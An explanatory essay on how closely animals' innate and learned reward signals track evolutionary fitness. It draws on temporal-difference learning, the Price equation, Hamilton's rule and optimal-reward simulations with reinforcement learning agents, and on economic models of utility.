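# Must learned reward signals stay aligned with evolutionary fitness?

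## Fitness, innate reward and learned value

Animals that learn tend to repeat whatever their brains register as rewarding, such as food, warmth or company. Natural selection produced the capacity for reward, but the amount of reward an animal collects matters to selection only through its effect on reproduction. Reward and reproductive success usually increase together, because an animal that finds food rewarding eats, and an animal that eats is more likely to breed. They can also diverge, and evolutionary biology, psychology and computer science all bear on how far.

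*Spatial memory obviates following behaviour in an information centre* is a study of Egyptian fruit bats in the Hula Valley of northern Israel, which has more than 13,000 mapped fruit trees, not counting orchards. On any night a bat feeds at a small subset of the trees, and it returns to the same ones for weeks, relying heavily on memory. Trees sprout, die and give way to orchards much faster than bat lineages evolve, so no bat can inherit a map of the valley. But it very probably inherits a liking for sweetness. Most newborn mammals prefer sweet tastes, as the twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* notes, and human babies show the preference in their facial expressions and sucking. Selection over many generations made sweetness rewarding, while each bat has to learn which trees to visit.

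### Fitness

An organism's fitness is its expected genetic contribution to later generations. Evolutionary models measure this in several ways, which Smith, Doulcier and colleagues (2026) sort out in *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models*. The simplest measure is absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring over one full life cycle. Relative fitness compares that number with that of others in the population.

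Fitness is measured by expected, rather than actual, offspring, so a bat that an owl catches in its first year may still have had high fitness. Smith and colleagues recount the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's classic result that, in a population of constant size, a new mutation that raises expected offspring by a small fraction s has only about a 2s chance of establishing itself. Roughly 98 in 100 mutations with a 1% advantage therefore die out through bad luck.

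An organism's fitness is also defined only relative to a range of environments. Smith and colleagues give the example of an annual plant whose seeds can either germinate or lie dormant. If every year is alike, the best strategy is for all the seeds to germinate, but if some years bring a drought that kills every seedling, a lineage whose seeds all germinate dies out in the first drought. The relevant range for a reward function is its ancestral environments, the conditions in which selection shaped it.

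An individual's genes can reach later generations through other relatives as well as offspring, because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness therefore also counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness, which is one half for full siblings and one eighth for cousins. This gives Hamilton's rule, that selection favours helping when c < rb, where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r the relatedness between them. A bat that gives up one pup so that its full sister can raise three more increases its inclusive fitness, since half of three is more than one. So selection can favour a reward for tending a sister's young.

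Inclusive fitness is easy to miscalculate. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, stress that each offspring may count only once, so a helper gets credit for the help it gives but not for the help it later receives. They are responding to Fromhage and colleagues, who argue that inclusive fitness fails to predict how organisms behave and want to replace it. Wild and West think these failures arise because the critics strip out more of the social environment than W. D. Hamilton's original definition does.

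### Reward comes from inside the animal

Innate reward is a signal that drives learning and whose triggers are inherited. Psychologists also call it primary reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each state or event, and the evaluator is the inherited mechanism that computes innate reward. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) call the evaluator the "critic". The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn behaviour from a numerical reward.

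*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer article by the same group (Singh, Lewis and colleagues), adopts the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz's distinction between rewards, which are objects or events that make an animal come back for more, and reward signals, which neurons in its brain produce. Animals learn from the signals. When a bat eats a fig, the outside world supplies only an event, sugar on the tongue, and everything that makes the event good happens inside the bat. Calling the fig the reward is harmless in ordinary speech, but it is misleading when asking what selection could have shaped, because bats did not design figs to be rewarding to them.

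The value of the same sugar can change with the state of the body. *The Human Sweet Tooth* reports that preference for sweetness rises when, for instance, extra insulin leaves less glucose in the blood. Singh and colleagues point out that animals that lack nothing will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain, although it brings them no food or other external benefit. The evaluator can respond only to what the body detects, such as sweetness, and no sense organ detects fitness.

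Innate rewards extend well beyond food and water. Under some conditions hungry rats explore an unfamiliar space before they eat, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn that exploring leads to food. These findings count against the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all motivation comes from bodily needs, or from things that an animal has learned to associate with satisfying them. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made exploration rewarding too, presumably because curious animals left more descendants.

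### From reward to value

Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats escape from puzzle boxes, gave the basic rule of learning from reward. His law of effect, set out in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation when satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely when discomfort does. To avoid guessing about feelings, Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve. He distinguished satisfaction from benefit, writing that "Nature's adaptations are too crude". People find overeating and drunkenness satisfying, for example, but get no satisfaction from many things that are useful to them.

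The law of effect does not easily explain learning from delayed rewards, as when a foraging bat has to choose a direction long before it tastes any food. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after a cat turns the button. He thought the cat would learn fastest in the first box and would almost certainly never learn to escape from the last.

The value of a state is the animal's learned estimate of the reward still to come from it, with later reward counting for less. Actions can have values too. Once a tree has a high value, reaching it can reinforce whatever the bat did to get there. The sight of the tree has then become a learned reward, a signal that is rewarding because it predicted an innate one. Psychologists call this secondary or conditioned reward.

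Values improve through prediction errors. A reward prediction error is the difference between what an animal gets and what it expected, and in the standard version, temporal-difference learning, "what it gets" includes the value of the state it has just reached:

error = reward + γ × (value of new state) − (value of old state)

new estimate for the old state = old estimate + α × error

Here γ is the discount on later reward and α is the learning rate. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* explains the intuition that if value suddenly jumps and the jump was predictable, the earlier state's value was too low.

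Suppose a bat passes a ridge, reaches a fig tree and eats. The fruit gives a reward of 1, all values start at zero, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α is 0.5. On the first night, moving from the ridge to the tree produces no prediction error because both still have a value of zero. Eating produces an error of 1, which raises the tree's value to 0.5. On the second night, moving from the ridge to the tree produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 before the bat eats, which raises the ridge's value to 0.225.

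| Night | Error on reaching the tree | New value of the ridge | Error on eating | New value of the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

If the tree keeps bearing fruit, its value approaches 1, the ridge's value approaches 0.9, and the errors shrink towards zero. If the figs are gone one night, the error is negative and the tree's value falls.

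Some neurons behave much like the error column. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes landmark recordings in macaques, in which 55 to 80% of the midbrain dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not react to a fully expected reward. Other laboratories have replicated the finding many times, but researchers now seriously dispute whether prediction error is the right account of dopamine. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that in mice the learning rate grows in proportion to the time between rewards, so packing more pairings of cue and reward into an hour does not produce more learning, contrary to what the simple update above would predict.

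This dispute is about how values are updated, and the distinction between innate reward and learned value does not depend on it. Any account of updating still needs something that counts as rewarding to begin with. It is unclear how the brain determines what counts, as Nathaniel Daw says in The Transmitter's *reward learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*.

### Two links

Two links connect the bat's fitness with its flight to the tree. Selection ties innate reward to fitness over generations, and experience ties learned value to innate reward within the bat's lifetime.

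Singh, Lewis and Barto put both into one simulation. Their agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained a unit of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, let agents learn under each of them for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and looked for the one that gave the highest average fitness. The locations of food and water varied from one lifetime to the next, while the need for water stayed the same. The best reward function penalised thirst, and each agent's learned values captured the route between its own food and its own water. (The researchers searched the reward functions exhaustively, so the result concerns which rewards work well and leaves open whether evolution would find them.)

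Experience can correct a mismatch between learned value and innate reward, but it may not correct one between innate reward and fitness. Suppose a farmer puts a net over the fig tree. The bat gets nothing, and after some nights of negative prediction errors it stops coming. Now suppose growers plant a new fruit that is as sweet as a fig but has hardly any nourishment. The bat's learned values can be accurate, since the new trees deliver the sweetness it expects. Unless the fruit also leads to another innate signal, such as nausea or persistent hunger, the bat has no error to learn from. The mismatch can then be corrected only over generations, as bats with different tastes reproduce at different rates.

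The phrase "learned reward signals" blurs the two links because it can mean either the output of the evolved evaluator, which learning runs on, or a signal that became rewarding during life, like the sight of the ridge. Whether the signal must stay aligned with fitness depends on which is meant. Selection can act on inherited differences between evaluators, so an evaluator that badly misleads the animals that have it tends to become rarer, at a pace that depends on how much it reduces their reproduction. An acquired signal disappears with the animal that acquired it, so selection can affect it only through the inherited machinery that produced it. During the animal's life, if anything corrects the signal, it is further experience of innate reward.

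### The Price equation

The difference shows up clearly in an equation that George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, published in 1970. In its simplest form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is any trait that one can measure, w is fitness, a bar marks the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is the average of the products of w and z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring.

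Let z be the strength of a bat's innate reward for sweetness, and w its fitness, measured as its number of offspring. Four bats have strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 and leave 1, 2, 2 and 3 offspring. For simplicity, each offspring has a single parent and inherits its strength exactly. Average strength is 2.5 and average fitness is 2. The products of w and z are 1, 4, 6 and 12, which average 5.75, so the covariance is 5.75 − 5 = 0.75. Dividing this by average fitness gives a rise in average strength of 0.375. A direct count agrees, since the eight offspring's strengths add up to 23, an average of 2.875, which is 0.375 above the parents' average.

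Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, emphasises that the equation follows from the definitions of its terms and cannot by itself predict what will happen in any particular population. The covariance equals the variance in the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line of fitness against the trait. Selection on the reward for sweetness therefore stops if all bats find sweetness equally rewarding, or if differences in that reward are no longer associated with differences in breeding success. Biologists call the second condition relaxed selection, and under it the trait can drift.

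The short form leaves out a second term, which Gardner calls transmission. This is the average difference between offspring and parent, weighted by the parent's relative fitness. It was zero above because offspring inherited their parents' strengths exactly. If the same four numbers instead represent the value each bat has learned to place on a particular fig tree, and bats that value the tree more still leave more offspring, the selection term is still +0.375. But every pup starts life placing no value on the tree, so the transmission term is −2.875 and the average drops from 2.5 to zero. Inherited differences that helped some of the parents learn the tree's value, such as a stronger reward for sweetness, can still build up over the generations.

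## What it means for a reward to be aligned with fitness

Calling a reward aligned with fitness can mean at least three things. It can mean that the reward correlates with fitness, so that whatever brings more reward also tends to bring more offspring. It can mean that the behaviour that collects the most reward also leaves the most offspring. Or it can mean that an animal that learns from this reward will leave more offspring, on average, than it would if it learned from any other reward it could have had. A reward can meet one of these definitions well and fail another badly.

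### A choice among four options

Suppose an animal makes one choice in its life, among options that lead to 10, 9, 1 and 0 offspring, and can learn exactly how much reward each option brings. Here are two reward functions it might have.

| Option | Fitness | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Reward 1's correlation with fitness is 81/82, or about 0.99, and Reward 2's is 1/82, or about 0.01. (All three columns average 5, and the squared deviations from that average add up to 82 in each.) But an animal that always takes the option with the most reward will choose B under Reward 1 and A under Reward 2, so it will have one more offspring under Reward 2.

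If option A disappears, the animal still chooses B, the best remaining option, under Reward 1. Under Reward 2 it chooses D, the worst, and leaves no offspring. The animal always chooses the highest-ranked option available, so errors lower in the ranking don't affect its fitness until the top option disappears.

How much this matters depends on how often A is missing. If A is available with probability p and the other options are always available, an animal with Reward 1 leaves 9 offspring every time, while one with Reward 2 leaves 10p on average. Reward 2 is better only if A is available more than 90% of the time. It also matters how well the animal can tell options apart. If it cannot distinguish its two most rewarding options and picks one of them at random, then even when A is always available, it averages 9.5 offspring under Reward 1 (from A or B) and only 5 under Reward 2 (from A or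 D).

### Three definitions

Correlating reward with fitness across single states can mislead, because the fitness of a behaviour depends on everything it leads to. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) instead compares whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The paper measures how well reward functions that engineers write for artificial learners match a person's preferences, but the same measure works for fitness. P is the number of pairs of trajectories that reward and fitness rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the score is (P − Q)/(P + Q), which runs from −1 to 1. In the example above, Reward 1 agrees with fitness on five of the six pairs of options and scores 0.67, while Reward 2 agrees on three and scores 0.

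*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) counts a reward as aligned when maximising it also maximises fitness. By this test, only Reward 2 is aligned while all four options exist, and only Reward 1 is aligned once A is gone. A reward that leads to 9 offspring when 10 were possible fails the test just as one that leads to none does. The paper also points out that when other animals are learning and evolving too, the behaviour that maximises an animal's fitness keeps changing, and there may be no fixed reward function for evolution to settle on.

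The remaining definition is the optimal reward function of Singh and colleagues. In the notation of their longer article, slightly simplified, it is

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with e ~ P and h ~ ⟨L(r), e⟩

L is a particular learner, with its senses, memory and learning rule. R is the set of reward functions it could have, and P is the distribution of environments it might face. For a given reward function r, the learner lives in an environment e drawn from P and learns from r, which produces a life history h with fitness F(h). The expected fitness of r is the average of F(h) over many such lives, and the optimal reward function is the one in R with the highest expected fitness.

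Fitness here covers the animal's whole life, including the mistakes it makes while still learning. Muslimani and colleagues argue similarly that, for artificial learners, judging a reward only by the best behaviour it could lead to is too narrow when performance over a lifetime matters. The optimal reward function is also only the best in R, and R may be a poor set because evolution is limited in what it can encode. And it is optimal only for one kind of learner in one range of environments. In the four-option example, the animal that confuses its top two options does better with Reward 1, and the animal that never confuses them does better with Reward 2 as long as A is nearly always present.

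This definition is the most useful of the three for thinking about evolution, because selection acts on the offspring that animals actually leave. It treats a reward as aligned with fitness to the extent that learning from it leads to behaviour that raises fitness in a stated range of environments. The optimal reward function for a given learner is therefore the most aligned one.

One member of R, which Singh and colleagues call the fitness-based reward, gives fitness itself as the reward, for example one unit at the birth of each child. Since it is in R, the optimal reward function can never do worse than it. Their experiments measured whether another reward can do better, and by how much.

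### A penalty for thirst

In the food-and-water simulation, only eating increased fitness, but thirsty agents could not eat. Eating relieved hunger for one step. Drinking relieved thirst for longer, with a 10% chance on each later step that thirst would return. The agents used Q-learning, a version of the value updating described earlier that keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. Each reward function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

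The best reward function that Singh and colleagues found was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A fitness-based reward would be the same whether or not the agent was thirsty, since thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Many of the 3,240 reward functions led to higher fitness than the best fitness-based one, and all of these penalised thirst when the agent was hungry.

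The size of the penalty mattered a great deal. Fitness peaked when being thirsty as well as hungry cost an extra 0.04 per step, and only a fairly narrow range of penalties around that value beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives than the best one did, but those agents had so much to gain from drinking that they did not eat often enough. (In the bottom row the best function pays more to a thirsty agent than to one that has drunk. Singh and colleagues leave these states out when they calculate the penalty, because agents spent so little time in them.)

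People also find this balance hard to strike. Muslimani and colleagues report that reinforcement learning practitioners have struggled to write good rewards for this world. When they asked 11 practitioners to choose among candidate reward functions for it, showing them the ranking score described above raised their rate of successful choices by 41%. The study is small, but it suggests that agreement across whole trajectories is useful evidence about a reward, even though it does not establish which reward is best.

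### Opening boxes before there is food

The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes, again in random corners. A closed box contained prey. When an agent opened a box, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat. The box then opened fully and the prey escaped. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal added one unit of fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes.

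They ran this in two versions. In one, the boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, agents lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food at all for the first 10,000, so that nothing an agent did in the first half of its life could earn it any fitness at the time. These are the best reward functions for the two versions:

| State of the agent and boxes | Food throughout | Food only in the second half |
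|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open and one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In both versions, opening a box is rewarding in itself. When food was there from the start, a hungry agent got a positive reward when a box was half open. When food came late, that reward was slightly negative, but it was still higher than the −0.05 the agent got on almost every other step, so the agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. By the time the food arrived, it already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, and its fitness rose at a nearly constant rate from then on. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only started learning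 at step 10,000 that opening boxes leads to food.

The best reward function also changed what the agents eventually did. They learned to run back and forth between the two boxes and eat from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited near one box for it to close. Running was the better strategy in most of the environments, because an open box takes ten steps to close on average and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer. As with thirst, the incentive could be too strong. Under some reward functions, agents kept both boxes open even more of the time but did not stop to eat.

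The reward for opening boxes resembles what psychologists call intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake. Singh and colleagues argue that it differs from the reward for eating only in degree. Both rewards are for behavior that predicts reproduction, but eating leads to offspring more directly than play does.

### Why a limited learner can do better with a different reward

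Agents achieved higher fitness when they pursued something other than fitness because a reward function both specifies a goal and supplies the information from which the animal learns to reach it. A reward that specifies the goal perfectly can still give the animal very little information about how to reach it.

Singh and colleagues cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an animal that completely understood its world would do strictly better if it cared only about its expected number of descendants than if it also cared about eating or sex. Similarly, even a simple fitness-based reward would have led the agents in the box world to the fitness-maximising behaviour if they could have learned for long enough in unchanging conditions, but their lives were too short.

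The effect of learning speed is easiest to see in a technique called potential-based reward shaping. An engineer gives every state s a score Φ(s), such as how close it is to the fig tree, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the animal moves from s to s′. The animal now gets a bonus for approaching the tree and pays it back if it leaves. Over a whole life, the discounted bonuses add up to

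γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), the score of the starting state, so the bonuses shift the total reward by the same amount for every life that begins in the same state. Muslimani and colleagues prove that shaping preserves the ranking of trajectories, including random mixtures of them, as long as they share the same distribution of starting states. The shaped reward therefore agrees with fitness on exactly the same pairs of trajectories as the original did, and the same behaviour maximises it. Yet an animal may learn much faster from the shaped reward and so leave more offspring, which is an improvement only under Singh and colleagues' definition.

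Shaping's influence fades as the animal learns. In the box world with late food, a shaping bonus for opening boxes would help only if it lasted until the food arrived. Shaping also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so it does not help a learner that can never find or carry out that behaviour.

Singh and colleagues built a third world for such a learner. The agent, drawn as a bird, searched three dead-end corridors for a worm it could see only when standing on it. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned using a model of its world that it had learned from experience, but it could not remember where it had just looked. Its model predicted food where it had eaten before, and when only eating was rewarded, the bird usually got stuck.

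The researchers then let the reward include a bonus for novelty, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best combination gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps the birds ate this many worms on average:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 60.5 |
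| Eating and novelty, in the best proportions | 408.7 |

Birds that learned from a reward only for eating worms, which was all that counted toward fitness, did far worse than birds that moved at random. This reward is perfectly aligned by the test of Abrantes and colleagues, since more reward means more worms, so this is a clear case of a reward that passes the test but leads to low fitness. The novelty bonus worked because it made the bird check each corridor in turn, which largely made up for its lack of memory.

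*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010), a further paper by part of the same group, compared the novelty-seeking bird with one that kept track of which corridors it had checked since its last meal. The novelty-seeker ate about 65% as many worms per step.

Sorg and colleagues also directly varied one limitation, the number of steps the bird could plan ahead. In this version the bird could see the worm, but reaching it could require looking up to eight steps ahead. They found the best reward for each planning depth from zero to nine. With no planning, the bird moved at random whatever the reward was. At a depth of eight or more, the reward for eating alone already led to the best possible behaviour. In between, the novelty bonus helped a lot, and at some depths it improved behaviour as much as two extra steps of planning. They conjecture that other limitations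 would show the same pattern, with the largest gains for learners of intermediate ability.

Most animals presumably fall in that middle range. But the researchers built these worlds to expose particular weaknesses, and in the worm experiments they chose the novelty bonus because they expected it to help. All the experiments also use meals as a proxy for offspring. They show that the best reward can differ a lot from fitness, and why, but they are weak evidence of how large the difference is in any real species.

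### Whose fitness?

In all these simulations, an agent's fitness depended only on what it ate. Real animals also affect their relatives' reproduction, so the same reward can look well or badly aligned depending on whose reproduction is counted. A reward that leads a bat to give up a pup to help her sister reproduce lowers the bat's personal fitness, but raises her inclusive fitness whenever Hamilton's rule (c < rb) holds.

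Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, turn inclusive fitness into a reward for artificial agents. Each agent carries a string of made-up genes, and h is the fraction of genes on which two agents match. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus h times its partner's payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, so an agent that learns only from its own payoff learns to defect. With the combined reward, cooperating changes the total by hb − c, which is positive exactly when c < hb, the condition in Hamilton's rule with h in place of relatedness.

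Rosseau and colleagues report two experiments. In the first, 64 agents with different genomes all played one another and could recognise each opponent but not its genes. They learned to cooperate with opponents for which h was greater than c/b and to defect against the rest. When they learned from their own payoffs alone, they always defected. In the second, agents could not tell opponents apart, but they lived in communities of eight with identical genes and mostly met their neighbours. Cooperation was more common with the combined reward than without it, and more common still when communities had little contact with each other and when b was large compared with c.

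The first experiment's match with Hamilton's rule is partly built in, because the reward already contains the rule's terms. The experiment shows that simple learners can find the behaviour the reward favours, but it did not involve natural selection. Also, h differs from biological relatedness, which measures how much more alike two individuals are than random members of the population. Two individuals picked at random would have a relatedness of zero. In this experiment, each gene had only two variants, so two random genomes matched on half their genes on average, and the agents treated strangers like full siblings.

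In earlier work, Abrantes and colleagues went further and let agents live, reproduce and die in a simulated world. At every time step, a living agent's reward was the sum of the shares of genes it had in common with each living agent, including itself. When it died, it received a final reward for the copies of its genes that would exist afterwards, with later copies counting for less. This reward measures the success of the genes, and the agent is only one of their carriers.

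In the simpler of their two worlds, agents cloned themselves, so any two shared either all their genes or none. Behaviour went through four stages. The agents first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they gathered enough food to reproduce, and violence within families rose because relatives met more often. In the third stage, they learned to recognise kin and spare them. In the fourth, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them, which passed on half their stored food. Average lifespan fell and the population grew. To check that this cannibalism benefited the family, the researchers prevented one family's members from attacking each other, and the family ended up smaller. Before the fourth stage, the same ban had made the family larger.

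An agent that cared only about its own survival and offspring would have no reason to let itself be eaten. The final reward therefore looks badly misaligned with fitness measured by the individual, but well aligned with fitness measured by the gene. No animal could have this reward, because computing it requires the genomes of everyone alive and some estimate of what happens after the agent's death. Abrantes and colleagues say it is possible only in a simulation, where the reward comes from outside the agent.

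To speed up training, Abrantes and colleagues often replaced the exact reward, based on the number of living relatives, with a cruder one. They rewarded agents for the food that they and their relatives collected, weighted by shared genes. Food arrives at once, whereas the number of living relatives changes slowly because a family that forages badly takes a while to starve. With the exact reward, the larger networks went through the same four stages, but more slowly and less smoothly. The researchers regard the exact reward as more correct and used it when they compared their method with a standard evolutionary algorithm. The food reward is another case of a limited learner benefiting from a reward that differs from the actual objective.

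A third possibility is that a reward could be aligned with the fitness of the group. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), agents collected apples in groups of five, in two games where selfish play hurts the group. In one, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, for no reward. In the other, apples stop growing back if the players pick them too fast. Each agent learned from the apples it collected plus an extra reward, which a small neural network computed from how well all the players had been doing. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted these reward networks.

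The reward networks hardly helped when each agent had its own, selection depended on that agent's own apples, and groups formed at random. In the cleaning game, these groups did no better than agents without any extra reward, who ended up with nothing. In the other game, they did only moderately better. The researchers then gave all five players in a group the same reward network and selected networks by the group's total. The agents then cooperated in both games, even though selection on the rest of each agent still depended on its individual returns. Separate networks also worked if cooperative agents played mainly with other cooperative agents.

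Hamilton's rule helps explain the pattern. When everyone in a group carries the same reward network, that network's score rises if one player gives up an apple so that another can have two. This amounts to a relatedness of 1, and the rule then favours any help that gives the recipient more than the helper loses. Sorting cooperators together also makes those who benefit from a cooperative reward more likely to carry a similar one. But few animals live in groups whose members all have an identical reward function. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme differs from standard models of selection between groups, because agents keep switching reward networks, and they suggest that among humans such a network might be more like a shared cultural norm. Their agents also had perfect knowledge of one another's rewards. The result is good evidence that the level of selection changes which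 rewards evolve, but weaker evidence that selection between groups has shaped rewards in nature.

A reward based on genes can count different things. Rosseau and colleagues plan to move their agents into a larger world with food, water, combat, reproduction and mutation, and propose three rewards to try there, though they have no results yet. The first counts each distinct genome still in existence, weighted by its similarity to the agent's own. A hundred copies of a genome therefore count the same as one, and extra copies help only by making extinction less likely. The second adds births and subtracts deaths, with the same weights. The third counts every living carrier of the agent's genes and is essentially the reward that Abrantes and colleagues used.

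Abrantes and colleagues propose rewarding the logarithm of the growth in gene copies from one step to the next. Under that reward, a lineage that usually multiplies but occasionally drops to zero gets a total reward of negative infinity. An example is an annual plant whose seeds all germinate just before a drought.

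## Why rewards track fitness only roughly

Singh and colleagues' simulated animals did best when they were rewarded for something other than fitness, such as relief from thirst. Economists, who describe people as maximising utility, face the same puzzle. If natural selection shaped people and only descendants count, it is odd that people get utility from food, warmth and sex. In *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, Rayo and Robson (2012) ask why a rational creature would not get utility only from offspring and treat food purely as a means to having them.

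Most economists use utility merely to summarise the choices a person makes. The models in this section treat it as brain activity that drives choice. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) calls this substantive utility. Utility in this sense is close to innate reward, and a utility function serves as a reward function.

### Too few offspring to learn from

An animal can't reliably learn which of its habits work by counting its offspring. The main reason, given in Robson's *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001), is that an individual has only a few offspring, whereas it can sample food every day. If it fed in one way and counted its young, then fed in another way and counted again, it would be comparing tiny samples and would sometimes keep the worse habit.

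Suppose one feeding habit leads to 2.0 offspring per lifetime on average and another leads to 2.2. Suppose also that the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, in which the variance equals the mean. If n animals live by each habit, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((2.0 + 2.2)/n). For the true difference of 0.2 to equal two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a signal from noise,

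2 × √(4.2/n) = 0.2, so n = 420.

That is 420 lifetimes for each habit, and an animal has one. Now suppose the same habits bring a small animal 100 and 110 calories a day, with a standard deviation of 30 from day to day. After n days of each,

2 × √(2 × 30²/n) = 10, so n = 72.

The animal can compare the two habits in 144 days. (Two standard errors is a lenient threshold, since the observed difference will fall short of it half the time, but it is equally lenient in both cases.) Real animals can learn well from food. Robson describes an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two food sources with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some food early to learn which source was better, and came within 5% of the highest possible payoff.

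Offspring also arrive too late to be much help in learning. By the time an animal has raised enough young to compare two habits, it has little life left to use the result, and some of its young will breed or fail to breed only after it has died. The delay between a meal and a grandchild is far longer than the five hundred seconds Thorndike thought too long for his cats to learn from, and the animal eats thousands of other meals in between.

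Calories are useful evidence only if they lead to offspring, and the animal cannot learn in 144 days whether they do. It can inherit that information instead. In an example from Robson and Robalino, option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and to one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal tries each option once, commits to the one that did better, and picks at random after a tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3. A third of the animals that learn this way therefore settle on the worse option. As a group, these learners average 14/9 offspring once they have committed, while animals born with a preference for A average 15/9. This lead of about 7% compounds, so after ten generations the lineage with the inborn preference has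 grown about twice as much as the other.

The inherited preference has to be for the right amounts as well as the right things. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) considers an animal that chooses repeatedly between options with unknown probabilities. It shows that a simple rule of thumb, which uses no beliefs about probabilities, is optimal for evolution if the animal's utility comes from its expected rate of producing offspring. It also shows that any rule that is optimal whatever the probabilities must work as if it contained this utility function.

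The exact function matters. Suppose that offspring increase with the square root of food, and that one patch always yields 4 units of food while another yields 0 or 9 with equal chances. The second yields more food on average (4.5 units), but the average square root is only 1.5, compared with 2 for the first. An animal that liked food in proportion to its amount would choose the second patch and have fewer offspring on average. Its liking has to level off at the right rate, and no individual has enough offspring to work out that rate for itself.

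Robson compares rewards to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gives to positions. The program cannot search to the end of the game, so it looks a limited number of moves ahead and scores the position by the pieces left and their arrangement. These scores could come from statistics on many completed games. A bishop's score stands in for the bishop's contribution to winning, much as the pleasure of food stands in for food's contribution to reproduction.

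### Inherited and local information

Robson and Robalino offer an explanation for why animals inherit preferences and make choices rather than inheriting a fixed routine. They imagine an animal that decides which foods to look for and where. If the chance of finding each food in each place stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix the whole routine. But these chances usually change too quickly. The effect of a varied diet on reproduction changes much more slowly, so an animal does better if it inherits preferences among foods and learns for itself where to find them.

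Preferences are also a compact way to store information. Robson points out that specifying the right choice for every pair of N options takes N(N − 1)/2 instructions, while giving each option a value takes only N. For 100 foods, that is 4,950 instructions compared with 100 values.

Economists describe this division of labour with the principal-agent model, which they normally apply to a firm's owner (the principal) and its manager (the agent). The manager knows more about the firm's daily business, so the owner leaves decisions to him and ties his pay to the firm's success. Kenneth Binmore, an economist, suggested treating evolution as the principal, the individual as the agent and utility as the agent's pay. This is a metaphor, since selection has no aims. When these economists speak of what nature "knows", they mean regularities that lasted long enough for selection to fit preferences to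 them.

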